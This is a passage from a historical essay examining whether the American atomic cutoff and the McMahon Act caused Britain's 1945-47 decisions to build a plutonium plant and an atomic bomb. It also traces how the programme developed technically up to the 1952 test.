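The government filled the senior posts quickly. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, became head of armament research at the Ministry of Supply. Christopher Hinton set up the headquarters of the production organisation at Risley in Lancashire in February 1946. In March Lord Portal, who had led the Royal Air Force for most of the war, agreed after some persuasion to become Controller of Production, Atomic Energy, with direct access to the prime minister.

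Portal's appointment followed from the production decision and is good evidence that ministers meant it. Penney later designed the British bomb, but his appointment is harder to interpret. Nobody gave him that task in January 1946, and he did not learn of the January 1947 decision to build a weapon until that May. Somebody may still have wanted him in place to design one, since few people in Britain knew more about atomic bombs. He spent much of 1946 helping the Americans with their bomb tests at Bikini, at General Groves's request, while Washington was refusing to help Britain build a plant.

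### Why the dates matter

GEN 75 approved the plutonium plant two days before McMahon introduced his bill and more than seven months before it became law. The creation of the research establishment and the appointments of Penney and Portal also came before the Act, so it could not have caused any of these decisions.

A law can influence decisions before it is passed, as when a firm moves its factory because it foresees a tax, but British ministers in December 1945 could hardly have foreseen Section 10 of the McMahon Act. They had no text to react to, and the first version of McMahon's bill, when it appeared, still offered some prospect of exchange with other countries. They could have foreseen only that the Americans might become difficult.

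The more serious reply is that American officials had stopped cooperating before Congress voted, and that this wider cutoff, rather than the law itself, drove Britain to act. That argument holds only if enough of the cutoff had happened by 18 December 1945.

According to *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, Attlee complained in June 1946 that the British had learned at the end of the war that American information would stop until the two countries made new arrangements. Attlee gave this as his reason for going to Washington in November 1945. There was also ill will among American officials in private. US State Department papers record that when the secretaries of state, war and the navy discussed the Combined Policy Committee in October 1945, the navy secretary, James Forrestal, worried that the British might use it to raise the whole question of the future. The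 secretary of state, James Byrnes, meant to plead with Truman not to press the subject of consultation.

By December the British could see more encouraging signs. They had the memorandum of 16 November, signed by the president. Early in December Byrnes chaired a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, and the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that it appointed Groves, Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft a full agreement. This was to be an executive agreement, which a president can make without a Senate vote. It would replace the Quebec Agreement entirely, including the clause that left Britain's commercial use of atomic energy to the president's judgement, so on paper Britain was about to get better terms than it had during the war.

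When GEN 75 met on 18 December, information had stopped flowing, but ministers had good grounds for thinking it would start again. Attlee's later account to Truman fits this. He said that at the end of the war the British had begun to think about atomic development at home, expecting to draw on what the joint project had learned, and that his officials had made clear in the talks that the British programme would include large-scale plants. The British planned on having both the plants and American help, much as Roitto argues. Roitto dates the emerging trouble over collaboration to February and March 1946, and the breakdown of collaboration to between April and August.

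Ministers were therefore planning a plant while they still expected American help, which counts against the causal claim.

### A British decision as a cause of the American refusal

Britain's plans may partly have influenced the American law. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a briefing he wrote several years later as the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson lists the things that changed the relationship after the war. The first is Britain's decision to start a production programme, which would need raw materials and American know-how. The others are the search for international control and the prospect of American legislation.

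Arneson says news of the British plutonium plan reached Washington while the two sides were working on the draft agreement. The news raised "very sharply" the question of whether the United States should help build such reactors in a country that would be so exposed in a future war. An enemy might bomb them or, though Arneson doesn't spell this out, capture them. The British had not concealed the plan. Other US State Department papers record Makins pointing out that Britain had told both the committee and Groves about Portal's programme, and that people had the impression the Americans were cool or even hostile towards it.

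If Arneson is right, Britain's decision to make plutonium helped cause the cutoff, which is usually said to have caused the decision. I don't put much weight on his ranking, since he was writing for American officials who might have to defend the refusal to the British. Groves and Byrnes had disliked the November terms before they knew of the plan, and would probably have resisted them anyway. But the sequence he describes is plausible.

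### From deadlock to protest, February to June 1946

The draft agreement went to the Combined Policy Committee in February 1946. It provided for a full exchange of the information each country needed for its own atomic programme. The American members then raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires states to register international agreements with the UN. Registration would have made a secret atomic pact public just as the UN began to discuss international control.

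To avoid having to register the terms of cooperation with the UN, the British proposed that the committee record them in its own minutes. On 15 April the American members, supported by the Canadian member, answered that this too would change the basis of the Quebec Agreement and would have to go to the UN. According to Arneson, the British replied that this left the November memorandum without effect, that cooperation was neither full nor effective, and that Britain was not getting the information it needed for its programme. The Americans said that nothing must endanger the UN talks, and the committee handed the dispute back to the governments.

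The committee also had a British claim to uranium before it that day. During the war, all of the joint supply had gone to the United States. The US State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* asked to divide the supply equally between the United States on one side and Britain and Canada on the other, backdated to the defeat of Japan, on the ground that the costs were shared in the same way. Arneson reports an interim arrangement by July that split new ore equally between the United States and Britain, after which British stocks grew far beyond current needs. The cutoff therefore applied to designs and engineering experience, while Britain still received ore for a pile.

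Attlee cabled Truman on 16 April, arguing that "full and effective" cooperation had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. The large plants were in the United States only because the allies had divided the work that way, so the engineering knowledge had built up there too.

Truman wrote back on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to supply designs for a post-war British plant, and that the language of the November memorandum was "very general". If anyone had told him that it meant helping to build another plant, he wrote, he "would not have signed the memorandum". He added that such help would be unwise for both countries, and that he did not want people to say the allies had agreed on a new atomic plant the day after calling for international control.

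Truman had a good case on the Quebec Agreement, which left exchanges about large plants to special arrangements and allowed them only as far as they would help finish the wartime bomb. His case on the later papers was weaker, and the passages of the cable that he printed in his memoirs do not mention the promise made at Hyde Park.

Attlee urged Mackenzie King to take a strong line on the meaning of the memorandum, but King declined, as Acheson (1946) reported on 6 May in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*. The Canadian embassy instead sent a letter saying that Canada had always given the Americans full information and had a US official permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant. Acheson took the letter as a way of avoiding the question.

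Attlee sent a long reply on 6 June, though Truman's memoirs give the date as the 7th. He went back to 1941 and said that Britain had helped the American project "in the confident belief" that it would share in the results. That arrangement, he said, had let British scientists concentrate on radar and jet engines. He was surprised that Washington would not make a new agreement, keep to the old ones or carry on informally. He asked why the two countries could still pool raw materials but not information. Truman did not answer immediately, and says in his memoirs that he could not state a policy until Congress had acted.

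Attlee already planned to build a plant and wanted American help with it. He did not suggest in any of this that Britain would build one only if the Americans refused. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), published by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), records that on 3 May, two weeks after Truman's refusal, Attlee told the Commonwealth leaders that he still hoped for a full exchange with the Americans. Portal then reported that design work had begun on a uranium factory at Springfields, near Preston, and that his staff had started to consider sites for the pile and the plutonium plant. Attlee doubted that international inspection would work and thought it essential to go ahead in the meantime.

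### Was the plutonium for bombs?

Defenders of the usual story can still argue that approving a plutonium plant in December 1945 did not commit Britain to making bombs. Ministers might have wanted the plant for industry and turned to weapons only after the Americans shut them out.

Some of what they said supports this. Hansard (1945) records Herbert Morrison, Attlee's deputy, telling the Commons on 30 October that the government wanted to develop the process in Britain, certainly as far as it had economic uses. By Arneson's account, Britain similarly told the Americans that the plutonium was for research and for "eventual industrial or military application". At the Commonwealth meeting in May, the Australian prime minister, Ben Chifley, worried that weapons might take too much of the limited supply of fissile material and hold back industry, so at least one of Attlee's allies saw a real choice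 between the two.

But research did not require a plant on this scale, because the research establishment was to have its own pile. Industrial use was a distant hope, and Morrison said that the economic uses were "only possibilities so far", while the one certainty was a highly explosive weapon. A government short of money seems unlikely to have given the highest urgency to a possibility. The planners also measured the plant's output in bombs. On 19 December, the day after ministers approved the plant, the Chiefs of Staff had an item on atomic bomb production on their agenda, according to the title of The National Archives' *Meeting with Directors of Intelligence. Strategic Aspects of Atomic Bomb Production* (1945).

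Ministers must also have noticed the connection between atomic energy and bombs. In the debate that Morrison answered, the Labour MP Raymond Blackburn had explained that any country using atomic energy in peacetime would also be able to make bombs, since a working pile produces plutonium. The Washington declaration, which Attlee had signed and which Hansard (1945) printed two weeks after the debate, said that the military use of atomic energy depended largely on "the same methods and processes" as the industrial use.

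The civil alternative that ministers probably did have in mind depended on the United Nations. Britain could put the plant's plutonium to peaceful use if international control succeeded, and would have the material for bombs if it failed. In December 1945 nobody knew which would happen, and approving the plant while leaving the weapon for later suited both outcomes. The production decision therefore committed Britain to being able to build a bomb, but not to building one.

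### July and August 1946

The later steps fit the usual story better. In July 1946 the Chiefs of Staff recommended that Britain acquire atomic weapons, and the Cabinet's Defence Committee accepted this on 22 July. Truman had refused to help three months earlier, and the House of Representatives had passed McMahon's bill two days earlier. Both the refusal and the expectation of the Act could have influenced the Chiefs.

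The Defence Committee accepted the principle of a British bomb ten days before Truman signed the Act. Lord Tedder, the chief of the air staff, formally requested one on 9 August. Although his request came eight days after the signing, it was the next administrative step after the committee's decision rather than a reaction to the Act.

The production decision came before the Act, so the Act cannot have caused it, and the timing makes the wider cutoff a very unlikely cause. Either could still have been a cause of the weapon decision of January 1947, which came after both. An older worry about relying on the Americans, which went back to Cherwell's advice in 1941, could also have influenced ministers, even while cooperation seemed to be going well.

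It also leaves open whether Britain would have stopped at plutonium if the Americans had supplied the bombs. Truman recalled in his memoirs that, until UN control took effect, the British wanted either atomic weapons from the United States or the data to start making their own. If he remembered correctly, American bombs might have been enough for a time. But he was writing ten years later, and in the messages he went on to describe, Attlee asked for information about plants and a share of the uranium, not for weapons.

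## The reasons ministers gave and the case made against the bomb

Ministers approved the bomb itself only on 8 January 1947, after a year of American refusals. The papers leading up to that decision are the most likely place to find any signs that the cutoff changed a minister's mind.

### Attlee's memorandum and the Chiefs of Staff

Attlee set out his views on 28 August 1945 in a memorandum for the few ministers who handled atomic matters. Quinlan thinks Attlee wrote it himself because the style is so laconic. Attlee thought the bomb had made even the modern conception of war "completely out of date" and that governments now had to end war altogether. The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'* quotes his view that Britain and the United States were responsible "as never before for the future of the human race". The online discussion *Wasn't Attlee wrong?* reproduces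 his more practical complaint that the government could not plan the country's future "while this major factor is uncertain".

None of these passages contains an argument for a British bomb. Attlee pictured the two countries as partners who could use their lead to change how states dealt with one another. A month later he wrote to Truman about the lessons of the last war. He thought events had confirmed the 1930s argument that "the only answer to the bomber was the bomber", but the threat of retaliation had not stopped anyone from bombing cities. If states went on making atomic bombs without changing their relations, he expected them sooner or later to use the bombs "for mutual annihilation".

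The Chiefs of Staff had more faith in retaliation. In October 1945, Wheeler shows, they advised that the best defence was probably "the deterrent effect that the possession of the means of retaliation would have". They accepted that international control might be the only alternative to mutual destruction, but they did not see how anyone could inspect the remote parts of the Soviet Union. They warned that delaying Britain's programme while diplomats negotiated "might well prove fatal to the security of the British Commonwealth".

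Wartime evidence supports Gowing's view that the idea of a British deterrent was already entrenched. General Groves later said that in 1943 Churchill wanted atomic energy as protection against Russian blackmail. In May 1944 Groves suggested keeping no bombs in Britain because the country was so exposed to attack. British officials in Washington replied that a threat to retaliate would work only if Britain had "some of these weapons under our own control".

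In December 1945, according to The National Archives, the Chiefs also estimated that the United States was making 50 bombs a year and that the Soviet Union could be doing the same by 1953. They thought Britain and Canada together could make 60 a year by 1950. In July 1946 a committee under Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had helped to develop radar, estimated that between 30 and 120 Soviet bombs, accurately delivered, would bring about Britain's collapse without an invasion. At 50 a year, Soviet factories would need between seven months and two and a half years to make that many. The committee estimated that it would take several hundred British and American bombs to bring about the Soviet Union's collapse.

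On New Year's Day 1946 the Chiefs seem to have told Attlee that Britain needed hundreds of bombs rather than scores, and they later asked for 200 by 1957. The plutonium plant that ministers had just approved could supply about fifteen a year, so 200 would have taken thirteen years. A country that wanted the bomb mainly for show could have stopped at a handful, so the Chiefs, at least, meant what they said about deterrence.

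### Bevin arrives late, 25 October 1946

After Lord Portal took charge of production in March 1946, he began to doubt that a reactor was the right way to make bomb material. He heard that the Americans had almost entirely shut down their plutonium reactors at Hanford because of the Wigner effect, in which neutrons knock atoms in the graphite core out of place. When he visited the United States in May, Groves advised him not to build a reactor at all.

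The other route was a gaseous diffusion plant, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. British scientists were also interested in re-enriching used fuel from a pile to make scarce uranium go further. A diffusion plant would cost £30 million to £40 million, compared with about £20 million for the pile and its chemical plant.

GEN 75 considered the proposal on 25 October 1946. Michael Perrin, Portal's deputy, later recalled that the ministers were about to turn it down because of its cost when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, came in late. Bevin told them he did not mind for himself, but he didn't want any future foreign secretary to be "talked at or to" by an American secretary of state as he had just been by James Byrnes. Britain had to have "this thing", he said, "whatever it costs", with a Union Jack flying on top of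 it.

If Perrin was right, American behaviour turned a British refusal into an approval in a single afternoon. No other evidence links American behaviour to the decision so directly. But he told the story on television in 1982, thirty-six years after the meeting, and the sparse GEN 75 minutes neither record Bevin's words nor rule them out. Historians also attach the remark to different meetings. In *The Nuclear Certificate*, Hennessy places it in October 1946, while *What's the Context?* uses it to introduce the decision of January 1947 and notes that the January minutes give Bevin's views in a more measured form.

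Those minutes support the substance of Perrin's story, since Bevin also objected in January to leaving the field to the Americans. They cannot confirm that ministers were about to say no in October, or that one man changed their minds. Those are the details a witness telling a good story thirty-six years later is most likely to have exaggerated.

Even if Perrin remembered everything correctly, the ministers came close to rejecting a diffusion plant, not the bomb. They had approved the pile ten months earlier. Refusing the plant would have been risky, because it would have left Britain relying on a type of reactor that was giving the Americans serious trouble, but the programme could have continued. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 used plutonium, and the diffusion plant eventually built at Capenhurst, near Chester, did not start producing highly enriched uranium until 1954.

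It is also unclear whether Bevin was upset about the atomic cutoff. Perrin did not explain what Byrnes had been talking about, and Bevin and Byrnes had spent much of that year arguing over the peace treaties. Perrin reported that Bevin complained of being lectured by a stronger ally. Without the McMahon Act, or even with American bomb designs, Bevin would still have faced a secretary of state whose country had the bomb while Britain did not.

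### The meeting of 8 January 1947

By the autumn of 1946 officials were planning and budgeting for British bombs that ministers had never formally approved. Perrin pointed out in September that the government had no "definite policy" on making them, and in November he wrote of a "tacit assumption" that Britain would do so. William Penney returned in October from the American tests at Bikini, and on 1 November he sent Portal a plan for a group to design and build the weapon, which he had typed himself for secrecy. Somebody had to authorise the staff and buildings the group would need. Portal told Attlee that "a decision is required", in a letter that Wheeler dates to 19 November.

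The timing of the decision therefore owed more to Penney's plans than to Congress. Although ministers approved the bomb only a week after the McMahon Act took full effect at the beginning of January 1947, Perrin had started asking for a ruling the previous September.

In a note to ministers dated 31 December, Portal set out three options: not developing the weapon, developing it through the ordinary departments, or developing it under special arrangements for secrecy. He supposed that the government would not favour doing without the weapon unless there was an international agreement to ban it or control it in some way. He did not name the return of American help as a condition.

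The British Academy's list of the papers includes a brief titled "Research on Atomic Weapons", which the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Edward Bridges, sent to Attlee the day before the meeting. Calling the project research made it sound like a modest next step, although the only purpose of the research was to build a bomb.

GEN 163 met once, on 8 January 1947, and approved the secret development of the bomb. The ministers who controlled spending were not there, and *What's the Context?* describes their absence as no coincidence. The minutes contain little discussion, but they include Bevin's argument that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development". He added that other countries might well develop atomic weapons too, and that Britain must make its own unless an effective international system could prohibit them.

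Wheeler links Bevin's remark about a monopoly to the McMahon Act, which people in London saw as a betrayal. That makes the remark the best documentary support for the claim that the Act led Britain to build its own bomb. Bevin's change of position also supports the claim. In November 1945 he urged the Commons to accept a temporary American monopoly, but fourteen months later, after the Americans had refused to cooperate, he would not accept one.

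But Bevin had called the monopoly temporary, and he belonged to the committee that approved the plutonium plant the following month. His remark in January is also ambiguous. He may have objected to American control of atomic knowledge, in which case he would have been satisfied if the United States had kept its wartime promises. Or he may have objected to the Americans being the only ones with bombs, in which case shared knowledge would not have satisfied him until Britain built its own bombs. He may never have distinguished between these two objections.

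Attlee's behaviour that week is harder to explain. On 5 January he had sent Bevin a memorandum attacking the Chiefs' plans to bomb the Soviet Union from bases in the Middle East. He called their approach a strategy of despair, doubted that it would deter Moscow and feared that it would provoke a war. Three days later he raised no recorded objection to making the bomb that this strategy would need. On 13 January he gave way on the bases too. Field Marshal Montgomery, the head of the army, claimed in his memoirs that he had persuaded the other two Chiefs to join him in threatening to resign.

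The writer Phil Braithwaite later claimed that the Chiefs had used the same threat to force the bomb on Attlee. Wheeler finds no evidence for this, though he thinks they would very likely have threatened to resign if Attlee had tried to stop the programme. Attlee did not try. Since 1945 he had wanted Britain to become the second country with the bomb, although he believed that armed deterrence would end in war.

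Attlee explained the decision in 1961 by saying that NATO did not exist in 1947 and that the United States might have become isolationist again. "We couldn't take risks with British security in the meantime," he said. He told his biographer Kenneth Harris that a decision against the bomb would have put Britain "entirely in the hands of the Americans". In both explanations he was worried about losing American protection rather than American information. The later creation of NATO may have shaped how he remembered his reasons, but he was already thinking along similar lines in November 1946, when he told Bevin, who was in New York, that Britain must not give the Americans "the impression that we cannot get on without them".

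Attlee's remark to Harris comes close to the Gaullist distrust of allies that Quinlan found almost nowhere in the papers, but Attlee's reason for distrust could change. He did not know whether American protection would be there, and he seems to have thought that a firm commitment would make a difference.

### Which reasons depended on the Americans

Ministers and their advisers had five main reasons for wanting the bomb. The table shows what would probably have happened to each reason in the three imagined worlds.

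| Reason | No Act | Promises kept | Defence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring an enemy with atomic bombs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Much weaker, if ministers trusted the guarantee |
| Standing as a great power | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Distrust of American protection | Unchanged | Slightly weaker | Weaker |
| Influence in Washington | Unchanged | Weaker, if Britain kept a say over the bomb's use | Unchanged or stronger |
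| Resentment at exclusion | Slightly weaker | Mostly gone | Depends on whether information came too |

The cutoff created only the last of these reasons. It made the distrust worse, but the British had worried about relying on the Americans since 1941. The resentment would have existed even without the Act, because Truman's refusal came before it.

Wheeler thinks Attlee and Bevin valued the bomb most as a way to keep the United States from withdrawing into isolation and to have some influence on American strategy. Quinlan noticed that British papers rarely explain how having a bomb would achieve this. A British bomb might even have given isolationists in Congress a reason to leave Britain to defend itself.

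Bevin felt short of leverage. On 2 January 1947 he told the Cabinet that he had "nothing to bargain with", no credits, coal or goods, according to the notes in The National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes*. He was describing foreign affairs in general, and a bomb that was still years away could not help with that winter's negotiations. But the remark helps explain why he would not give up the one field in which Britain had recently led the world. He would probably have wanted a British bomb for this reason even with an American guarantee, because a country that depends on another's weapons has even more reason to want a say in how they are used.

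The Chiefs wanted to deter a war that might be years away. They did not expect an early war with the Soviet Union, but planned for the possibility of one in about 1957. American policy in 1946 was a poor guide to what it would be eleven years later. Even a friendly president might have a successor who wanted to bring the troops home, so only a guarantee that looked permanent could have persuaded the Chiefs to do without a British bomb.

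One of the ministers' reasons, resentment of the Americans, came from the cutoff. How much that matters depends on how many reasons they needed. If either deterrence or national standing was enough by itself, they would have gone ahead without the resentment. If they needed every reason to justify the expense, removing one might have stopped them. The strength of the case against the bomb is therefore important evidence about the effect of the cutoff.

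### Blackett's argument for doing without

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had advised the armed forces during the war, made the most complete case against a British bomb. He sat on the committee of scientists, officials and military men that advised Attlee's government on atomic energy. In a November 1945 memorandum, he argued that making the bomb would not make Britain more secure in the long run.

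Blackett expected the Soviet government to treat a British bomb as further proof of hostile intentions and to respond aggressively. He wanted Britain to be neutral between the Soviet Union and the United States, and thought it could help, on its own, to slow the growth of suspicion between them by not building a bomb. He believed that conventional forces would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, even after it had atomic weapons.

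Tizard's committee later supplied figures that support this argument. If a few dozen bombs could ruin Britain but it would take several hundred to ruin the Soviet Union, Britain would suffer far more in any exchange. Building fifteen bombs a year would not change that for a long time, though it might give the Soviet Union a reason to attack Britain first. The Chiefs would have answered that deterrence does not require equal damage. The threat of losing several cities might be enough to deter an attack, and conventional forces could not pose that threat.

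Blackett's confidence in neutrality was the weaker part of his case. Britain had troops in Germany, relied on American money and lay within reach of any power that controlled the western European coast. It would have been hard to persuade Moscow that such a country was neutral simply because it had no atomic bombs.

The Chiefs curtly dismissed Blackett's memorandum, and Wheeler describes him as the only dissenter among the government's official advisers. Nobody told him about the decision of 8 January 1947, and when he met Attlee in February he repeated his objections to a programme that ministers had already approved. Attlee agreed that people should not exaggerate the Soviet threat. He had just made a similar argument about provocation in his quarrel over the Middle East, but he would not apply it to the bomb.

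A friendlier America would not have helped Blackett much. He wanted Britain to keep more distance from the United States, and reviving the wartime partnership would have tied the two countries more closely. If anything, American refusal gave Britain a chance to try the neutral policy he preferred.

### Could Britain afford it?

The objection on cost had more influence in Whitehall. The war had drained Britain's reserves and sunk a third of its merchant ships, and bombing had destroyed about 250,000 homes. The country was living on loans of $3.75 billion from the United States and $1.25 billion from Canada, and would spend most of it by August 1947. In the first weeks of that year factories stopped work for lack of coal. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, was pressing the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, to cut military spending.

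The bomb also needed engineers, steel and building workers that Britain could otherwise have used to repair houses or make goods for export. A government that could not pay for its imports had reason to ask whether a weapon for the late 1950s would make it safer. Supporters of atomic energy could reply that it might eventually help industry recover, though in 1946 nobody knew when.

On the estimates of the time, the pile, its chemical plant and the diffusion plant would together have cost between £50 million and £60 million, or roughly 6 per cent of the American loan at about four dollars to the pound. That was enough to alarm a chancellor, but it would not have bankrupted the country. Hennessy writes in *The Nuclear Certificate* that when Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee's government had hidden a £100 million budget for the bomb from Parliament. If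 the government could hide that much, the bomb had probably not forced visible cuts.

American help would have weakened the financial objection, because tested designs and advice on the reactor problems at Hanford would have made a British programme cheaper. The dispute in October 1946 was about money, so by raising the cost, the American cutoff made ministers more likely to reject the bomb, even if Bevin's anger then pushed his colleagues the other way.

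Some economic ministers might have argued that Britain should not duplicate plants that a generous ally already had. The argument would have been stronger if the Americans had offered to supply the bombs or the uranium-235 as well as the designs.

### Tizard and the great-power habit

Tizard became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in November 1946, and the following January he took charge of the committee that set priorities for defence research. He tried and failed to bring atomic weapons policy under his control, which set him against Portal. By 1949 their dispute had become part of a wider argument about how much of the defence effort should go to atomic weapons.

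That year Tizard wrote the warning for which opponents of the British bomb still remember him, and which Gowing later printed: "We are not a Great Power and never will be again." He thought Britain was a great nation but would not remain one for long if it continued to behave like a great power. He also thought the country was mistaking a permanent economic weakness for a temporary one.

Tizard understood the danger, since his own committee had estimated how few bombs it would take to ruin Britain. But he questioned whether a country in Britain's position should try to do everything for itself. He was challenging great-power standing as a reason to build the bomb, and that was the reason American policy affected least. His argument was stronger the more Britain could depend on the United States, because an ally with dependable protection can concentrate on the forces the alliance lacks. In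 1946 Attlee could have replied that Britain had no such protection. By 1949 that reply would have been weaker, but Britain had already been working on the bomb for more than two years.

### How near the opponents came

Of Portal's three courses, no one at the meeting of 8 January 1947 seems to have argued for the one without a bomb. Wheeler finds no evidence that Attlee or his senior ministers tried to reverse the programme, and the Chiefs, Portal's organisation and the Ministry of Supply all supported it.

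The result might have been less certain with more ministers present. In November 1945 the full Cabinet had discussed whether to share atomic information with the Soviet Union. Some ministers wanted to offer it at once, arguing that a peace built on moral principles ought to begin with such an offer. Attlee opposed them because he feared Stalin would see it as weakness. Those ministers might well have resisted a British bomb fourteen months later, but Attlee never put the question to the Cabinet. Quinlan thinks that Labour governments kept nuclear matters secret partly to avoid challenges from senior colleagues who were deeply opposed.

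The decision could therefore have been much closer if Attlee had invited his critics, whatever the Americans did. A different American policy would have had to change the minds of the ministers he did invite, above all Bevin and Attlee himself. Bevin resented the Americans' monopoly, but he also expected other countries to build the bomb. Attlee feared an American withdrawal from Europe, which no exchange of technical information could rule out.

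The only reported near-defeat came in October 1946, and the report relies on Perrin's memory. He recalled that ministers hesitated over the price of a second source of bomb material, and that Bevin's anger at Byrnes decided the matter. If Byrnes had been more considerate, Britain might have gone without its diffusion plant for a time, but it would still have had the pile and the Chiefs' request for a bomb that used the pile's plutonium.

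## Whether the cutoff sped up or slowed down the British bomb

Britain tested its first atomic bomb almost five years and nine months after ministers decided to develop it, and six years and nine months after they approved a pile to make its plutonium. Claims that the cutoff sped up or slowed down the bomb can be about the date of the decision or the date of a working bomb, and an earlier decision did not always mean an earlier bomb. Ministers angry with Washington could have approved a bomb a year early and still had to wait for the plutonium.

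| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 1945 | Ministers approve a pile to make plutonium |
| 8 January 1947 | Ministers approve the weapon |
| April 1947 | Engineers give up water-cooled piles |
| September 1947 | Building starts at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast |
| October 1950 | The first Windscale pile starts up |
| April 1951 | Builders finish the plant for extracting plutonium |
| June 1951 | The second pile starts up |
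| February 1952 | The extraction plant receives its first irradiated fuel |
| August 1952 | The weapon makers have enough plutonium for a bomb |
| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests the bomb |
| November 1953 | The RAF receives its first atomic bombs |
| February 1955 | The RAF receives its first Valiant, a bomber able to carry them |
| During 1955 | Britain has about ten bombs |

### Plutonium arrived last

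On 5 June 1952 the bomb went aboard the frigate HMS *Plym*, without its radioactive parts, for an eight-week voyage to Australia. The weapon makers at Aldermaston in Berkshire received their first shipment of plutonium that month and did not have enough for a bomb until August, so the core had to follow by air.

Builders finished the extraction plant on schedule, so it did not hold up plutonium production. It handled no radioactive fuel for another ten months because each fuel rod had to spend months in a pile and then 150 days under water while the most intense radioactivity died away. The first pile also ran about 30 per cent below its designed power, so plutonium built up slowly. The first piece of metal, cast at the end of March 1952, was too impure for a bomb. Penney's team met the date partly because they found a way to use 15 per cent less plutonium.

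The piles therefore determined how quickly Britain could build the bomb, and they depended on the production decision of December 1945. Construction began 21 months after that decision, and the first pile started running three years later. Approving the weapon sooner would not have shortened either period.

### Moving the weapon decision

The test came about two months after the plutonium was ready. The other parts of the bomb were ready by about July 1952. Suppose that each month's change in the weapon decision moved the completion of those parts by a month, and that the test always came two months after the last item arrived, whichever it was:

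| Weapon decision | Other parts ready | Plutonium ready | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months earlier | July 1951 | August 1952 | October 1952 |
| Six months earlier | January 1952 | August 1952 | October 1952 |
| January 1947, as happened | July 1952 | August 1952 | October 1952 |
| Six months later | January 1953 | August 1952 | March 1953 |
| Twelve months later | July 1953 | August 1952 | September 1953 |

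Britain would not have had the bomb sooner by deciding earlier, but deciding later could have delayed it by up to eleven months. The delay would probably have been shorter, because the weapon programme wasted much of its first year, and a government starting a year late could have recovered some of that time. Penney did not hear of the decision for four months. He asked for 220 staff, then found by mid-1948 that he needed nearly 500. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website on the history of nuclear weapons, Hinton's production organisation was at first responsible for making the plutonium core, and officials did not settle the division of work until mid-1948.

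Britain could not have made up all the lost time. Aldermaston's plutonium building was ready only in April 1952, and a plant at Windscale for another scarce radioactive material started work only in June. But people working to a deadline often finish just before it, so a close finish doesn't prove that they had no time to spare.

The cutoff could have brought the test forward by hurrying ministers into the weapon decision, but only if they would otherwise have waited until well into 1947 or later. There is little sign that they would have, because the timing of the decision followed from Penney's plan for a weapons group. If anything, Penney would have produced that plan sooner had he not spent seven months helping the Americans at Bikini.

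### What the British brought home

The British knew more about the weapon itself than about any other part of the project. Penney, Peierls and Fuchs had all worked at Los Alamos, and the first British design stayed close to the American plutonium bomb of 1945. When the McMahon Act took effect, American officials denied British scientists still in the United States access to papers they had written only days before. That was insulting, but it can't have delayed the British bomb much, since the scientists knew what was in the papers.

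British scientists knew least about making plutonium, and Chadwick was the only one who had visited the American production reactors. This gap dated from the war, when the Quebec Agreement limited exchanges about large plants to whatever would help finish the bomb. The post-war cutoff then stopped Britain from filling the gap with American information.

*Crucial?* (Lee 2022) examines the long dispute over how much Britain contributed to the wartime project. The official American history called the British technical and engineering contribution "practically nil". Lee thinks British writers have tended to exaggerate their country's part and American writers to play it down. How much the British contributed is a separate question from how much they learned, and even if their science deserves more credit, they were still short of engineering experience. People who had not helped to build the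 American reactors could not bring home much practical knowledge of how to build one.

Canada supplied much of what was missing. British staff at the joint laboratory in Montreal, which Cockcroft directed, designed a research pile that started up at Harwell in July 1948. The engineers learned much from it that they needed for Windscale. Another Montreal team worked out how to extract plutonium with a solvent. They tested the method on a spent fuel rod from Hanford, the American plutonium works, and recovered 20 milligrams.

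Hinton's engineers built a full-scale factory based on that work. They had good reason to worry, but the plant exceeded its production targets and ran for twelve years. The process also suited British needs better than the Americans' wartime process, which left the uranium in a form that was hard to recover. With full access to Hanford, Britain might have been tempted to copy the more wasteful method.

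The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) calls the British bomb "both an offshoot of the American program and an independent project". The weapon design drew much more on the American program than the factories did.

### What they had to find out again

British engineers first assumed that water would cool their piles, as it did at Hanford. A pile of that size needed about 30 million gallons of very pure water a day. Water cooling was also dangerous. Water absorbs neutrons, so if the supply failed, the reaction would speed up just as the pile lost its cooling. Groves told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised to hear any morning that one of his piles "had gone up".

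The Americans kept their piles at least fifty miles from any town of more than 50,000 people. Under American rules, the only suitable land in Britain was in the north and west of Scotland. Consultants suggested Arisaig, on the west coast, where Hinton's organisation would have struggled to find skilled workers. Meanwhile, his engineers found that fins on the fuel cans and a better air path would let ordinary air cool a pile large enough to make plutonium. Hinton estimated that doing without water would cut the cost by 40 per cent and shorten the building time. Portal agreed, and work on water cooling ended in April 1947.

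Britain might not have saved those sixteen months after the production decision even if the Americans had shared Hanford's drawings. The drawings would certainly have helped with a water-cooled design, but Britain would still have needed a remote site with a large source of pure water, and it might have spent longer trying to build at Arisaig.

The British more clearly lost time on graphite. Their piles needed thousands of tons of extremely pure graphite to slow the neutrons. The Manhattan Project had kept its graphite research from them, but a Canadian subsidiary of the project's main graphite supplier knew how to make the material and was willing to explain. The British also knew that graphite changes shape under neutron bombardment, but not in which direction.

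In 1948, after the two governments had agreed to exchange some information, the American reactor expert Walter Zinn visited Britain and told the engineers at Risley how graphite expands in a reactor. They recalculated and found that their pile would not work. Building had already begun, and workers were machining the graphite blocks. The engineers turned the blocks on end, left gaps for them to expand and ordered another 800 tons of graphite. The following March, tests at Harwell suggested that British graphite behaved differently from American graphite and that the piles might last only two and a half years. Further tests in Canada were more reassuring, so Hinton went back to the 1948 design.

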